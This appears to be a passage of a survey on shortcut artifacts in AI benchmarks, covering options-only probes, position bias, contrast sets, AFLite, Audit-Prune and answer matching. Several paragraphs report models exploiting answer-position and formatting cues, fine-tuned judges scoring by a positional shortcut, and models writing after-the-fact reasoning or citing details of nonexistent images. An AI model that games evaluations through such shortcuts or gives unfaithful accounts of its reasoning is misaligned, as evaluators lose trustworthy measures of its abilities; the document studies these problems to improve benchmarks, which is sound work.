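| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
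| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |

The average falls from 63% to 47%. That is still high for models without images, so the finding holds in a weaker form. The figures also conflict with another of the paper's claims, that for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

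Even chance can be the wrong baseline if a model favours one answer position. In Ovcharov's test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the questions, above the 25% expected from random guessing. But it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions. Ovcharov calculated the score expected from a model's position preference alone by multiplying the share of its answers at each position by the share of correct answers there, then adding the results. This gives 28.7% for Llama, nearly all of its score. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, compared with the 25.0% expected from its position preference.

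He also ran a version that needs no such estimate. For 400 questions, he placed the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. If a model's choices don't depend on what the options contain, its accuracy at each position is the rate at which it picks that position, so the four accuracies must add up to 100%. For Amazon's Nova Pro they added up to 108.5%, which is within the range expected by chance. For GPT-5.6 they added up to 200.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was strongly biased toward the last position, scoring 12.2% when the correct option came first and 65.0% when it came last, but its total of 142.7% shows that its choices also depended on the content.

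These questions remained after Ovcharov removed those that another model could answer from the options alone. When the question was hidden, eleven models kept between 38% and 54% of their accuracy. For nine of the eleven, the score without the question was about what they would have gotten from their habit of favoring certain answer positions, so the ratio of the two accuracies measured almost nothing.

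### Working out the missing question

Even after these corrections, a high score may not mean the benchmark is flawed. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options, without the questions, for 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. Letting the models reason before answering raised their options-only accuracy in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and longer reasoning added little. More reasoning should have helped if the models were exploiting cues in elaborate ways.

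To find out how the models chose, the researchers read 180 of the reasoning texts that three of the models had written for ARC. Some models used shallow cues, and one picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements, or tried to guess the question. When a model guessed a question and then picked the right option, its guess matched the original question in 83% of cases on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it picked a wrong option, its guess matched in 9% of cases on ARC and 13% on MMLU.

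Balepur and colleagues conclude that a benchmark is not always flawed when a model can choose the right answer without seeing the question. A student shown only four statements about ecosystems could use knowledge of ecosystems to identify the false ones and work out what the examiner probably asked. On this view, a high score from the options alone can come from the ability the benchmark tests, or from a more demanding one.

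The contrast between 83% and 9% is weaker evidence than it looks, though. A model might pick the odd one out and then make up a question to justify its choice. If it picked the right option, its question would have the same answer as the original and may well resemble it. A question made up to fit a wrong option would have a different answer and probably wouldn't match. The gap could therefore appear even if guessing the question played no part in the choice.

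Whether it did depends on how far one can trust the written reasoning. Balepur and colleagues made three checks.

- Models usually gave the same answer with reasoning as without it, so the reasoning had not replaced their usual method with a completely different one.
- GPT-5 could tell from the reasoning which option a model had picked more than 90% of the time.
- The researchers altered the options of 42 questions, for example by duplicating the correct answer or replacing it with a false statement. The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

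A justification written after the fact would pass the check with GPT-5 just as easily, since it would also support the chosen option. The alterations were conspicuous, so the models' remarks about them don't show that they would report a subtler cue, such as a difference in style between right and wrong options. In experiments by Asadi and colleagues, models justified their answers with details of nonexistent images. Balepur and colleagues treat the reasoning as "soft evidence", which seems right. The reasoning can suggest how a model chose an answer, and researchers can then test that suggestion by changing the input.

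A model may also have memorized the question in training. None of the questions the models guessed matched an original word for word, but Balepur and colleagues can't rule out leakage. Ovcharov tested for it by hiding one wrong option and asking models to reproduce it. Examiners invent the wrong options, so a model can hardly derive their exact wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 8.6% of them almost word for word and GPT-5.4 reproduced 6.4%, which suggests some exposure to the exam. But when the question was hidden, neither model did better on those items than on the others, so memory probably doesn't explain their scores.

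Success through inferring the question is less of a problem for some benchmarks than for others. A model that infers a science question has shown some of the knowledge that a science test is meant to measure. But on a test of reading or vision, the same success is a problem, because the model answered correctly without the text or image it was supposed to interpret.

### A two-part test for shortcuts

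*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned the distinction into an automatic check. It gives the example of a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink. It might also pick it by reasoning that the other three are hard to dispose of and inferring that the question is about recycling.

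BenchMarker therefore flags a question only if models can answer it from the options alone and the question they infer differs in meaning from the original. Three leading models answer each item and guess its question, another model compares the guesses with the original, and a majority vote decides the result. When GPT-5 made the comparison, it agreed with human annotators on 82% of 271 items, compared with 64% for labeling every item sound.

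The second condition reduced the share of suspect questions on TruthfulQA from 83% to 6%. (The 83% is similar to Chandak and colleagues' result by coincidence, since they fine-tuned a small classifier and tested it on a version with two options.) Removing the flagged questions from 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models.

BenchMarker probably misses some shortcuts. If an item has both an easy cue and an easily inferred question, a model can use the cue to pick the right option, then write a plausible question around it, and the item will pass as sound. Chandak and colleagues describe earlier work that found such a cue in TruthfulQA. Choosing the odd one out answered many questions in the four-option version, which led to the release of the two-option version. The 6% is therefore better read as the share of questions for which the models' success has no legitimate explanation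 than as the share with a usable cue.

### When a probe finds nothing

A probe that scores at chance doesn't show that a benchmark is free of flaws, either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding code words to SNLI's sentence pairs. They added A, C or E to each premise and B, D or F to each hypothesis.

| Premise | Hypothesis with B | Hypothesis with D | Hypothesis with F |
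|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so a single code word gives no information about the label. A model can't use the code if it is given only premises or only hypotheses, but with both it can use the code words to predict every label without understanding either sentence. The exclusive-or examples have the same structure.

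To look for such patterns in the real SNLI, Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so the extra word let the model solve 15% of the examples it had got wrong. They consider the word useless to a person and count the gain as an artifact. Some of their examples are debatable. For instance, given the noun "train" and the hypothesis "A boy is playing with toys", a person might well think of a toy train and lean toward entailment.

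A failed probe shows only that one model found no pattern in one part of the input. Feng and colleagues compare this result to being free of one ailment, which doesn't mean a person is healthy.

### Changing the input to see what the model uses

To find out whether a tested model relies on a pattern, researchers have to show it complete inputs and change part of them. Srikanth and Rudinger did this for SNLI and a related dataset. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, then rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep its old answer. In one example, the premise describes a girl walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which entails the same hypothesis.

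RoBERTa, trained on the original data, was right on about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. It had therefore learned to use the premise even though the data contained easier patterns, but the artifacts still affected its predictions. Accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. Each kind had only 50 examples, so the 42% is a rough estimate, but it would make sense if the model still associated the details that SNLI's writers added to neutral hypotheses with "neutral", even after the edited premise confirmed them.

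*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tests all three claims on one benchmark, Who&When Pro. The benchmark contains records of AI agents that failed at a task, and a model acting as judge has to identify the step where the agent went wrong. Its makers produced the failures by inserting an instruction to err at one step. As a result, in 310 of 311 records from one agent, the faulty step is the last one with any written reasoning. A rule that picks the last step with reasoning is therefore 99.7% accurate on these records without using what the reasoning says.

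GPT-4.1 scored only 58.8% on these records and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 57.2%, even though the reasoning almost always ended at the error. Xu and Gao then filled the empty fields after the error with plausible reasoning, so the reasoning now ended at the last step, but the error stayed where it was. GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 points and Claude lost 9.0. None of the 361 answers they had previously gotten right moved to the last step, so neither model was using the end of the reasoning to find the error.

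Small models that Xu and Gao had fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels behaved differently. They scored at least 99.7% on the original records, which would have ranked them far above GPT-4.1 on a leaderboard. After the same change, a model with 8 billion parameters lost 31 to 36 points and one with 1.5 billion lost 98 to 99. The added text alone can account for at most about 9 of those points, judging by its effect on a classifier that cannot detect where the reasoning stops.

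Two systems can also reach similar scores by different methods. On another benchmark of failed agents, a classifier that sees one turn of the record at a time and GPT-4.1, which sees the record up to that point, each found 82 of 163 errors, but only 36 were the same. Comparing which items two systems get right, as Xu and Gao recommend, reveals this difference, while comparing total scores, as the ratio in *Mirage* does, would miss it.

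These tests require the auditor to suspect a particular pattern first. *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find one. The task was to predict whether a receptor on an immune cell binds to a given peptide, a short protein fragment. A 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the output of five biological analysis tools reached an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.49 for a model without the tools.

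Liu and colleagues began the audit by training a simple text classifier on the combined output of all five tools. It did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.49. They then trained a classifier on each tool's output separately, and the one for the third tool reached 0.64. Irrelevant text from the other tools had hidden the pattern. The third tool's classifier was most influenced by fragments of a file name that contained a protein structure's identification number. Numbers starting with 21 tended to go with binding and those starting with 17 with no binding, and a lookup table based on only the first two digits scored 0.70.

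So far, they had shown that the pattern exists and that a simple classifier can learn it. To test whether the fine-tuned model depended on it, they replaced every identification number with a placeholder and reran the model without retraining it. Its AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.50. Replacing the peptide sequences instead took slightly more replacements but gave an AUC of 0.82. So the model's performance depended on the identification number but not on the sequence of the peptide whose binding it was predicting.

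Deleting text can also lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. When Liu and colleagues removed headings and field names from the tool output, the AUC fell to 0.52. This took 3.6 million replacements, compared with about 51,000 for the identification numbers, and left text unlike anything in the model's training. A drop after a deletion is therefore convincing evidence of a shortcut only alongside a control that disturbs the input about as much, as replacing the peptide sequences did here.

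## Whether a benchmark can be repaired by editing or removing items

When an audit finds a pattern that predicts the answers, a benchmark's builders can write altered copies of some items or delete the items that contain the pattern. Either method can lower the score of the probe that found the pattern. It is harder to show that the repair hasn't left or created other patterns, and that the benchmark still tests the same ability.

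### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), an earlier paper led by Gardner, formally defines the editing method. A contrast set is any sample of inputs within a small distance ε of one example, each with its correct label. In practice, someone who knows the task changes a few words of the example, usually so that the correct answer changes too.

A model passes a contrast set only if it labels every example in the set correctly, and the share of sets it passes is its contrast consistency. This measure is strict even for a model that uses no shortcuts. A model that is right 90% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would pass only about 66% of four-example sets (0.9<sup>4</sup>).

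Low consistency can also be a sign of an artifact. Models did poorly on a contrast set for the attachment of prepositional phrases such as "with forks". The set contains many of the verb-preposition pairs that Gardner and colleagues later found near or above the threshold of their z-test, so the models may have been relying on those pairs.

### How often an edit should change the label

Edited examples can have artifacts of their own. Gardner and colleagues analysed this by imagining a new dataset made entirely of edited examples. An editor draws each example from a biased dataset, changes it and labels the result. The edit sensitivity *s* of a word is how often the label changes when an edited example contains that word.

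Suppose a word appears in 100 reviews, 80 positive and 20 negative, and an editor changes other parts of each review but keeps the word. If the edits change half of the labels in each group, 40 positive reviews become negative and 10 negative ones become positive, which leaves 50 of each. If the edits change every label, the edited set has 20 positive and 80 negative reviews, so the word now predicts the negative label as strongly as it used to predict the positive one. If *p* is the original share of positive reviews and *s* is the share of labels that change in each group, the share of positive reviews in the edited set is *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s*.

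Editors also add words, so let *e* be the probability that a word in an edited example was absent from the original. Under the assumptions of Gardner and colleagues, a word's absence gives no information about the label, so the examples that gain a word had evenly split labels before editing. The formula then uses (1 − e)p + e/2 in place of *p*. This leads to their Proposition 1, which states that the edited set is balanced for a word only if the original data were balanced for it, the label changes exactly half the time, or every occurrence of the word is new.

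Balanced data needs no repair, and making every occurrence of every word new would leave none of the original text. Gardner and colleagues therefore advise editors to change the label about half the time.

The proof assumes that the features, the chance of editing each one and the chance that the label changes are all independent, but people don't edit text that way. Suppose a balanced set has 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, none containing "not". An editor makes the positive reviews negative by inserting "not", and makes the negative ones positive by replacing their adjectives. Because every "not" was added by an edit, the formula predicts that reviews containing it will be half positive and half negative, but all of them are negative. Gardner and colleagues accept that no human editing process can meet their assumptions. They present the result as a guideline and advise builders to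 keep measuring edit sensitivity and artifacts during editing.

They checked the guideline on two contrast sets from the 2020 paper. In BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, the editors had changed the questions. Words had a median edit sensitivity of 0.429 and a mean of 0.348. Many words in the original questions were associated with "yes", but in the edited questions almost all words fell within the range expected by chance. That range is wider for words that occur less often, so a word can fall inside it without being evenly split between "yes" and "no" answers.

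In IMDb, a set of film reviews, the editors changed the label every time, so the sensitivity was 1.00 for every word. The overall pattern of artifacts still looked about the same after the edits. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that a word whose reviews go from 80% positive to 20% positive is just as far from an even split. Another is that an editor who makes a review negative replaces words of praise with words of criticism, which then appear in negative reviews as they did before.

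### Originals and edits together

Proposition 1 covers only the edited examples, but a builder can also publish them alongside the originals. Publishing both reverses the advice for words that the editor leaves in place. The table continues the example in which 80% of the original reviews containing a word are positive, with one edited review for each original.

| How often the label changes | Positive among the edits (%) | Positive among originals and edits together (%) |
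|---|---|---|
| Never | 80 | 80 |
| 42.9% of the time (the BoolQ median) | 54 | 67 |
| Half the time | 50 | 65 |
| Always | 20 | 50 |

If every edit changes the label, each unchanged word in a pair appears once with each label, so the combined set is balanced for these words. This holds without assuming independence, and it also holds for combinations of unchanged words. A model that relies only on the unchanged part of a review gives both versions the same answer, so it is right on exactly one of them and its contrast consistency is zero. The paired photographs in VQA v2 work on the same principle.

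The words that change can still reveal the label. If "great" appears only in the positive version of each pair and "awful" only in the negative one, a model can label both correctly by looking for those two words. One remedy for a sentiment benchmark is to vary the edits, so that some replace an adjective and others use negation or add a later sentence that takes back the praise.

Editing also takes a lot of work, because each edited text needs a new label that someone has to check. Deleting items avoids this work, because the remaining items have already been checked.

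### Filtering out the predictable items

The best-known automatic filter is AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced to build the benchmark of the same name. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) tested it on other datasets.

1. Train a language model on a small part of the dataset, then set that part aside for good. For WinoGrande this was 6,000 of 53,000 examples.
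2. Use the trained model to turn every other example into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
3. Split these examples at random into a training part and a held-out part, train a simple linear classifier on the embeddings in the first, and have it predict the labels in the second. Repeat this with many different splits.
4. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
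5. Delete a batch of the examples with the highest scores, provided the scores are above a threshold.
6. Go back to step 3 with the remaining examples, and stop when too few of them exceed the threshold or the dataset has reached its minimum size.

Repeating the filtering matters because each deletion changes which remaining examples are predictable. On SNLI, the model RoBERTa scored 62.6% after repeated filtering, but 72.1% when a single model picked out the same number of examples in one pass.

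This method does not require anyone to name a suspicious word, so it can find patterns that people have overlooked. The table shows some of its results on SNLI. Filtering with RoBERTa's embeddings left 92,000 of 550,000 training examples, and the random subset is a control of the same size.

| | Full SNLI (%) | Random subset (%) | Filtered with an older model (%) | Filtered with RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
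| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 78.9 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 53.6 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 82.3 | 77.8 |

Le Bras and colleagues conclude that the original benchmark inflated scores. RoBERTa's fall to 62.6% overstates the inflation, because the filter removed the examples that RoBERTa's own embeddings made easy. Its score of 78.9% on examples chosen with an older model is fairer evidence, and is still far below its original score. The hypothesis-only score also fell a long way, though a model without the premise could still beat guessing.

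People did worse on the filtered examples too. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may delete examples that are easy for legitimate reasons. Labeling errors may also account for some of the drop, since wrong labels are hard to predict. If 30 of 1,000 examples are mislabeled and a filter deletes 800 correctly labeled ones, the share of errors rises from 3% to 15%. But on artificial data in which the researchers had deliberately flipped some labels, AFLite removed most of the flipped examples.

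Filtering can also improve a training set. On the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail, RoBERTa did better when trained on a filtered third of SNLI than on all of it. On the pairs where the unbroken-run rule fails, its accuracy was 46.3% with the filtered third, 28.2% with the full set, and 19.6% with a random third.

*Dataset Cartography* (2020) sorts examples by how a model's confidence in the correct label changes during training. That confidence is high on average for easy examples and low for hard ones, and it fluctuates for ambiguous ones. Hard examples are often errors in the data, while training on the ambiguous examples gives good performance.

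Gardner and colleagues ran their z-test on a label-balanced set of ambiguous examples from SNLI and on a random sample of the same size. The ambiguous examples had far fewer artifacts, both strong and weak. This is encouraging because they were selected without specifying which words to look for.

They still object to discarding a whole example because of one word. SNLI's training set has 2,381 examples with "nobody", and all but 13 are contradictions. To make the word appear equally often with each of the three labels by deletion alone, a builder would have to discard all but about 18 of these examples. A model could then hardly learn the word from that dataset, and a test set cut the same way would hardly test it.

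### Six features of an answer's style

A builder can't see from AFLite's embeddings why an example was predictable. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) use six features that anyone can read: whether an answer begins with a negation, how many negation words it has, how much hedging it contains (words like "probably"), how many words it has, how long its words are on average, and how many of them are distinct. None of the six depends on the question or on what the answer means.

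A simple classifier that used only these six features labeled 68.9% of the answers correctly on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, with an AUC of 0.715. The two negation features mattered most, and without them the AUC fell to 0.592. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones.

The cleaning method Audit-Prune scores each question by comparing its true answer with its false one on each feature. If the two differ in the same direction as true and false answers do in the dataset as a whole, the method multiplies the size of the difference by the classifier's weight for that feature and adds the result to the question's score. Suppose true answers generally have more negation words and are slightly longer, and the classifier's weights are 1.0 for negation and 0.2 for length. A pair whose true answer is two standard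 deviations higher in negation but shorter than the false one scores 2.0 for negation and nothing for length.

The program deletes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and rescores the remaining pairs. It repeats this until the AUC falls to a chosen limit, here 0.53. Then it goes back through the deleted pairs and restores any that don't push the AUC above the limit, since some early deletions are no longer necessary. It restored 89 pairs, which left 476 of the original 790 in the final version, where the AUC of the six features is 0.528.

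Namjoo and colleagues also cut TruthfulQA to 476 pairs using AFLite, which left an AUC of 0.603, and by random removal, which left an AUC of 0.715. The comparison favours Audit-Prune because they used the same six features for both the cleaning and the test. They warn that a low AUC doesn't rule out other clues. There probably are some, because a model that Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned on the answers alone scored 83% on the uncleaned version, well above what the six features could achieve. Running the same answer-only test on the 476 pairs that Audit-Prune kept would be a better test of the repair.

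Namjoo and colleagues also advise caution about negation. TruthfulQA asks about things people wrongly believe, so the right answer is often a denial. One example in their paper is the question of what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. They still think that negation should not be such a strong clue to the right answer in a general test of truthfulness. This is a version of the dispute about "amazing" in film reviews. It is useful for a model to learn to doubt popular beliefs, but one that picks whichever answer contains "no" may have learned nothing about the belief in question.

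They found a plainer fault in HaluEval QA, a set of correct and invented answers used to test whether models can detect false statements. The invented answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. The six features reached an AUC of 0.973, which fell to 0.544 without the features related to length. Another benchmark, HaluBench, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval QA, and those examples have the same difference in length.

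Deleting items is a poor way to remove a strong pattern. If the false answer were longer in 95% of pairs, a builder would have to discard at least 90% of the pairs to make length uninformative. Rewriting the false answers to match the length of the correct ones would keep far more of the benchmark.

### Training on the test set

Checking a list of features can only reveal patterns that someone has thought of. To find others, *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a model on the benchmark itself before the benchmark is released. This test-set stress test is meant for benchmarks with images or video. In the October 2026 version of the paper, the builder divides the questions into five parts and trains a text-only language model on the questions, options and answers in four of them. The model then answers the questions in the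 fifth part without the image or video. The builder does this five times, holding out a different part each time, so that every question has a score from a model that was not trained on it.

Brown and colleagues subtract the same model's score without such training. The difference measures what the model could learn from the benchmark's patterns, excluding what it already knew. They used Qwen2-7B and measured the average probability it gave to the right option or, on questions with a numerical answer, how close it came.

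| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (objects and depth in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (questions chosen because they need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (college-level questions about images) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

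A program generated the VSI-Bench questions from templates, and the answers follow strong patterns. More than half of the answers to its counting questions are "2". Dishwashers are all about the same size, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's size without the video. CV-Bench has similar patterns. In questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of 64 cases.

MMMU shows why the subtraction is useful. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, yet Qwen2-7B gained nothing from training on the benchmark. Brown and colleagues infer that success without the images comes mostly from knowledge that models already have. However, the result depends somewhat on the scoring, and the gain is 5.4 points if one counts only how often the model's first choice is right.

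Splitting the questions at random can also inflate the probe's score, because questions about the same room may end up in both the training and test parts. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a room together, the gain on VSI-Bench was still 17.0 points.

A model can learn these patterns without being trained on the test questions. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made from the same templates as VSI-Bench. Its score on the benchmark rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the apparent progress didn't require the video.

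### Pruning with a control

To repair VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues wrote filters by hand for each type of question. One, for example, deleted questions about objects whose size is close to the average for their kind. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54%). On the remaining questions, the trained video model scored 32.0 without the video, down from 44.7, and 48.7 with it, down from 57.1.

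The gap between the scores with and without the video is better evidence than the score without it, which should fall once the questions that are easiest to guess are deleted. The gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When Brown and colleagues instead deleted 54% of the questions at random, it stayed at 12.4 on average, so the increase depended on which questions were removed. But only two of the seven models they tested showed a large increase, and those were the two that had done best without the video.

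They also tried an automatic method, iterative bias pruning, which deletes the most guessable questions in batches and reruns the diagnosis after each batch, much as AFLite does. At the same rate of deletion within each question type, it produced gaps of 14.1 to 14.7 points. A milder version that removed 19.5% of the questions left the gap unchanged. On MMMU, where the stress test had found little to remove, deleting 100 questions changed the gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points. Deleting 100 questions at random produced gaps of 4.6 to 8.8 points.

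Brown and colleagues did not repeat the stress test on the shortened VSI-Bench, so it is unclear how much a newly trained probe could still learn from it.

### A cleaned benchmark with a stronger clue

HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most sensible continuation of a short text from four options. Its builders took the correct endings from video captions and how-to articles and had an early GPT model write the wrong ones. They then put the wrong endings through adversarial filtering, which was meant to keep easy clues out of the benchmark from the start.

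For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 questions in the public validation set. It found grammar or spelling errors among the wrong options in 68.6% of questions and in the correct option in 24.1%. One wrong ending is a recommendation for car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". When the researchers removed the text the options were supposed to continue, about 68% of the tested models' predictions stayed the same, including many wrong ones.

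Gemini also flagged 85.1% of questions as having a nonsensical wrong option, but that figure is less certain because two people who checked 100 questions agreed on this point only 40% of the time.

PleIAs' *GoldenSwag* is a cleaned subset of HellaSwag containing about 1,530 of its questions. Chandak and colleagues report that models simply prompted with the options did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, as its makers had intended. But a model they trained to recognise correct options scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag, so by that measure the cleaning had made the problem worse.

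A prompted model picks the ending it ranks as most plausible, whereas a trained one can learn any difference between endings written by people and those written by an early GPT model. After items are deleted, the remaining endings still come from these two sources. The cleaned set may also be easier to learn from because it is more uniform. Chizhov and colleagues now say that filtering HellaSwag by their criteria would remove most of the video captions and leave mainly how-to articles. The 2026 revision of their paper replaces GoldenSwag with a set of tools for auditing benchmarks.

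Chizhov and colleagues ran these tools on three other benchmarks with two options per question, using the model Gemma 3 12B. On WinoGrande, which AFLite had filtered, Gemma scored 49.8% without the question, no better than guessing, but only 58.9% with the question. They attribute the low score without the question to the format, since each option is a single word and contains few clues about how someone wrote it.

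PIQA, which tests everyday knowledge of physical objects, did worse, with a score of 77.1% when the question was removed. Global PIQA, a manually corrected version in many languages, has far fewer grammatical errors, yet Gemma scored 79.7% on the English part without the questions. That part has only about 100 items, and a model may legitimately know which of two procedures is physically sensible. Still, correcting the language was evidently not enough to make the question necessary.

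These results suggest that benchmark builders should test a repair with a probe they did not use to guide it, preferably one trained on the repaired items. The results from Ovcharov's filtered exam for judges suggest the same.

### What the remaining items measure

Deleting items also changes the content of a benchmark. The losses from TruthfulQA are very uneven, though Namjoo and colleagues describe them as broad because all 37 categories keep at least one question. The cleaned version keeps 1 of 10 questions on politics, 3 of 16 on nutrition and 6 of 22 on superstitions, but all 11 on the model's location. The caveat about negation may explain part of this, because the true answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens. A score on the cleaned version therefore gives less weight to the beliefs that the benchmark was largely designed to test.

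The shortened VSI-Bench has a similar problem. The filters removed 324 of 378 medium-difficulty questions about the direction of one object from another, but only 5 of 217 easy ones. For this reason, Brown and colleagues released the shortened version as a separate benchmark and do not recommend it as a direct replacement for the original.

Sometimes the shift is intentional. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet, the monarch butterfly pictures they kept were much more varied than those they removed, and included a cocoon. They consider the filtered set a more accurate test of image classification. It is a better test of unusual cases, but a user who mainly needs to identify ordinary butterflies would learn less from it.

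One check on a shortened benchmark is whether it still ranks models in the same order. Across 14 open models, the rank correlation between the cleaned TruthfulQA and the full version was 0.915. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, but 8% of them had a lower correlation than the cleaned version, so removing items at random could have changed the order as much as the cleaning did. This comparison can't show which order is right. If some models had used negation as a shortcut and others had not, a successful repair should change the ranking.

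The choice of probe also affects which items are removed. Brown and colleagues compared the 200 VSI-Bench questions that their language model ranked as most exploitable with the 1,000 selected by a simpler statistical method. The two lists shared 68 questions, compared with about 39 expected by chance. Part of the difference between the lists may come from scoring, since only the scores for the first list were adjusted for what the model knew beforehand. Brown and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct pruned set.

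### Writing items that break the pattern

A builder can add questions that break the pattern instead of deleting the guessable ones. Brown and colleagues suggest choosing objects whose sizes vary more, or rewriting questions so the answers are more evenly spread. For TruthfulQA, this would mean adding pairs in which the true answer is a plain statement and the false one contains a negation.

To test their cleaning, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write such pairs, with false answers full of negation and hedging and short, direct true ones. The model's first "false" answers were often true, because denying a myth produces a true statement. Asked for a false answer about ostriches that began with a negation, the model might write that ostriches do not bury their heads in sand. The researchers then told it to put the negation elsewhere in the sentence, which led to odd phrases such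 as "Nothing rivals carrots for sharper night vision". Of 240 pairs the model generated, 131 remained after automatic checks, the removal of duplicates and a check against written sources.

They used these pairs to test nine classifiers trained to tell true answers from false ones. Five did significantly better when trained on the cleaned TruthfulQA instead of the full version. The one built on Llama 3.2 rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing. On 131 ordinary factual questions, cleaning made no significant difference to any of the nine. So several classifiers had learned to rely on style from the full version, and they relied on it less when trained on the cleaned one.

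The new pairs would not make a good benchmark by themselves. The classifier that uses only the six style features got every one of them wrong, so reversing its answers would give a perfect score. Like edits that always change the label, such pairs can balance a benchmark only when combined with the originals.

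## Whether the answer format and the grading should be replaced

Editing or deleting items doesn't change a benchmark's format. Chandak and colleagues argue that multiple choice is itself a fault because it replaces the task people care about with an easier one. People usually ask a language model a question and read the answer it writes, whereas a multiple-choice test requires the model to pick the right answer from several it is shown.

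Someone who could always tell whether a single answer is correct could pass any multiple-choice test by checking the options one at a time. But the ability to always pick the right option might not be enough to judge a single answer, because picking relies on knowing that one of the options is right.

One chemistry question in MMLU-Pro asks for the total change in entropy when 14 g of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The total is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Without the options, the model Gemma 3 27B calculated the change for the gas alone, 2.89 J/K. With the options, it did the same calculation, found no match and picked the nearest value, 3.2 J/K. The correct option, "0", was the only one without a unit, so a model making the same mistake could still have got the question right by picking the option that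 looked different.

### Answer matching step by step

Chandak and colleagues propose grading written answers by answer matching.

1. The tested model receives the question without the options and writes an answer.
2. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, that answer and a reference answer, which is the option the benchmark lists as correct.
3. The matcher decides only whether the two answers agree. The tested answer may use other words or be more specific, such as "Labrador" for "dog", but it must cover everything in the reference. Numbers must agree to within 1%.
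4. The score is the share of answers that match.

Unlike the matcher, a model that judges answers without a reference has to solve the question, which makes judging almost as hard as answering.

To compare grading methods, they used the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a rule-based program can check. They treated the program's grades of Qwen2.5-7B's written answers as the ground truth. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

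| Method | Agreement with ground truth (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 judging without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with the tested model judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, taking the option the tested model finds most probable | 0.07 |

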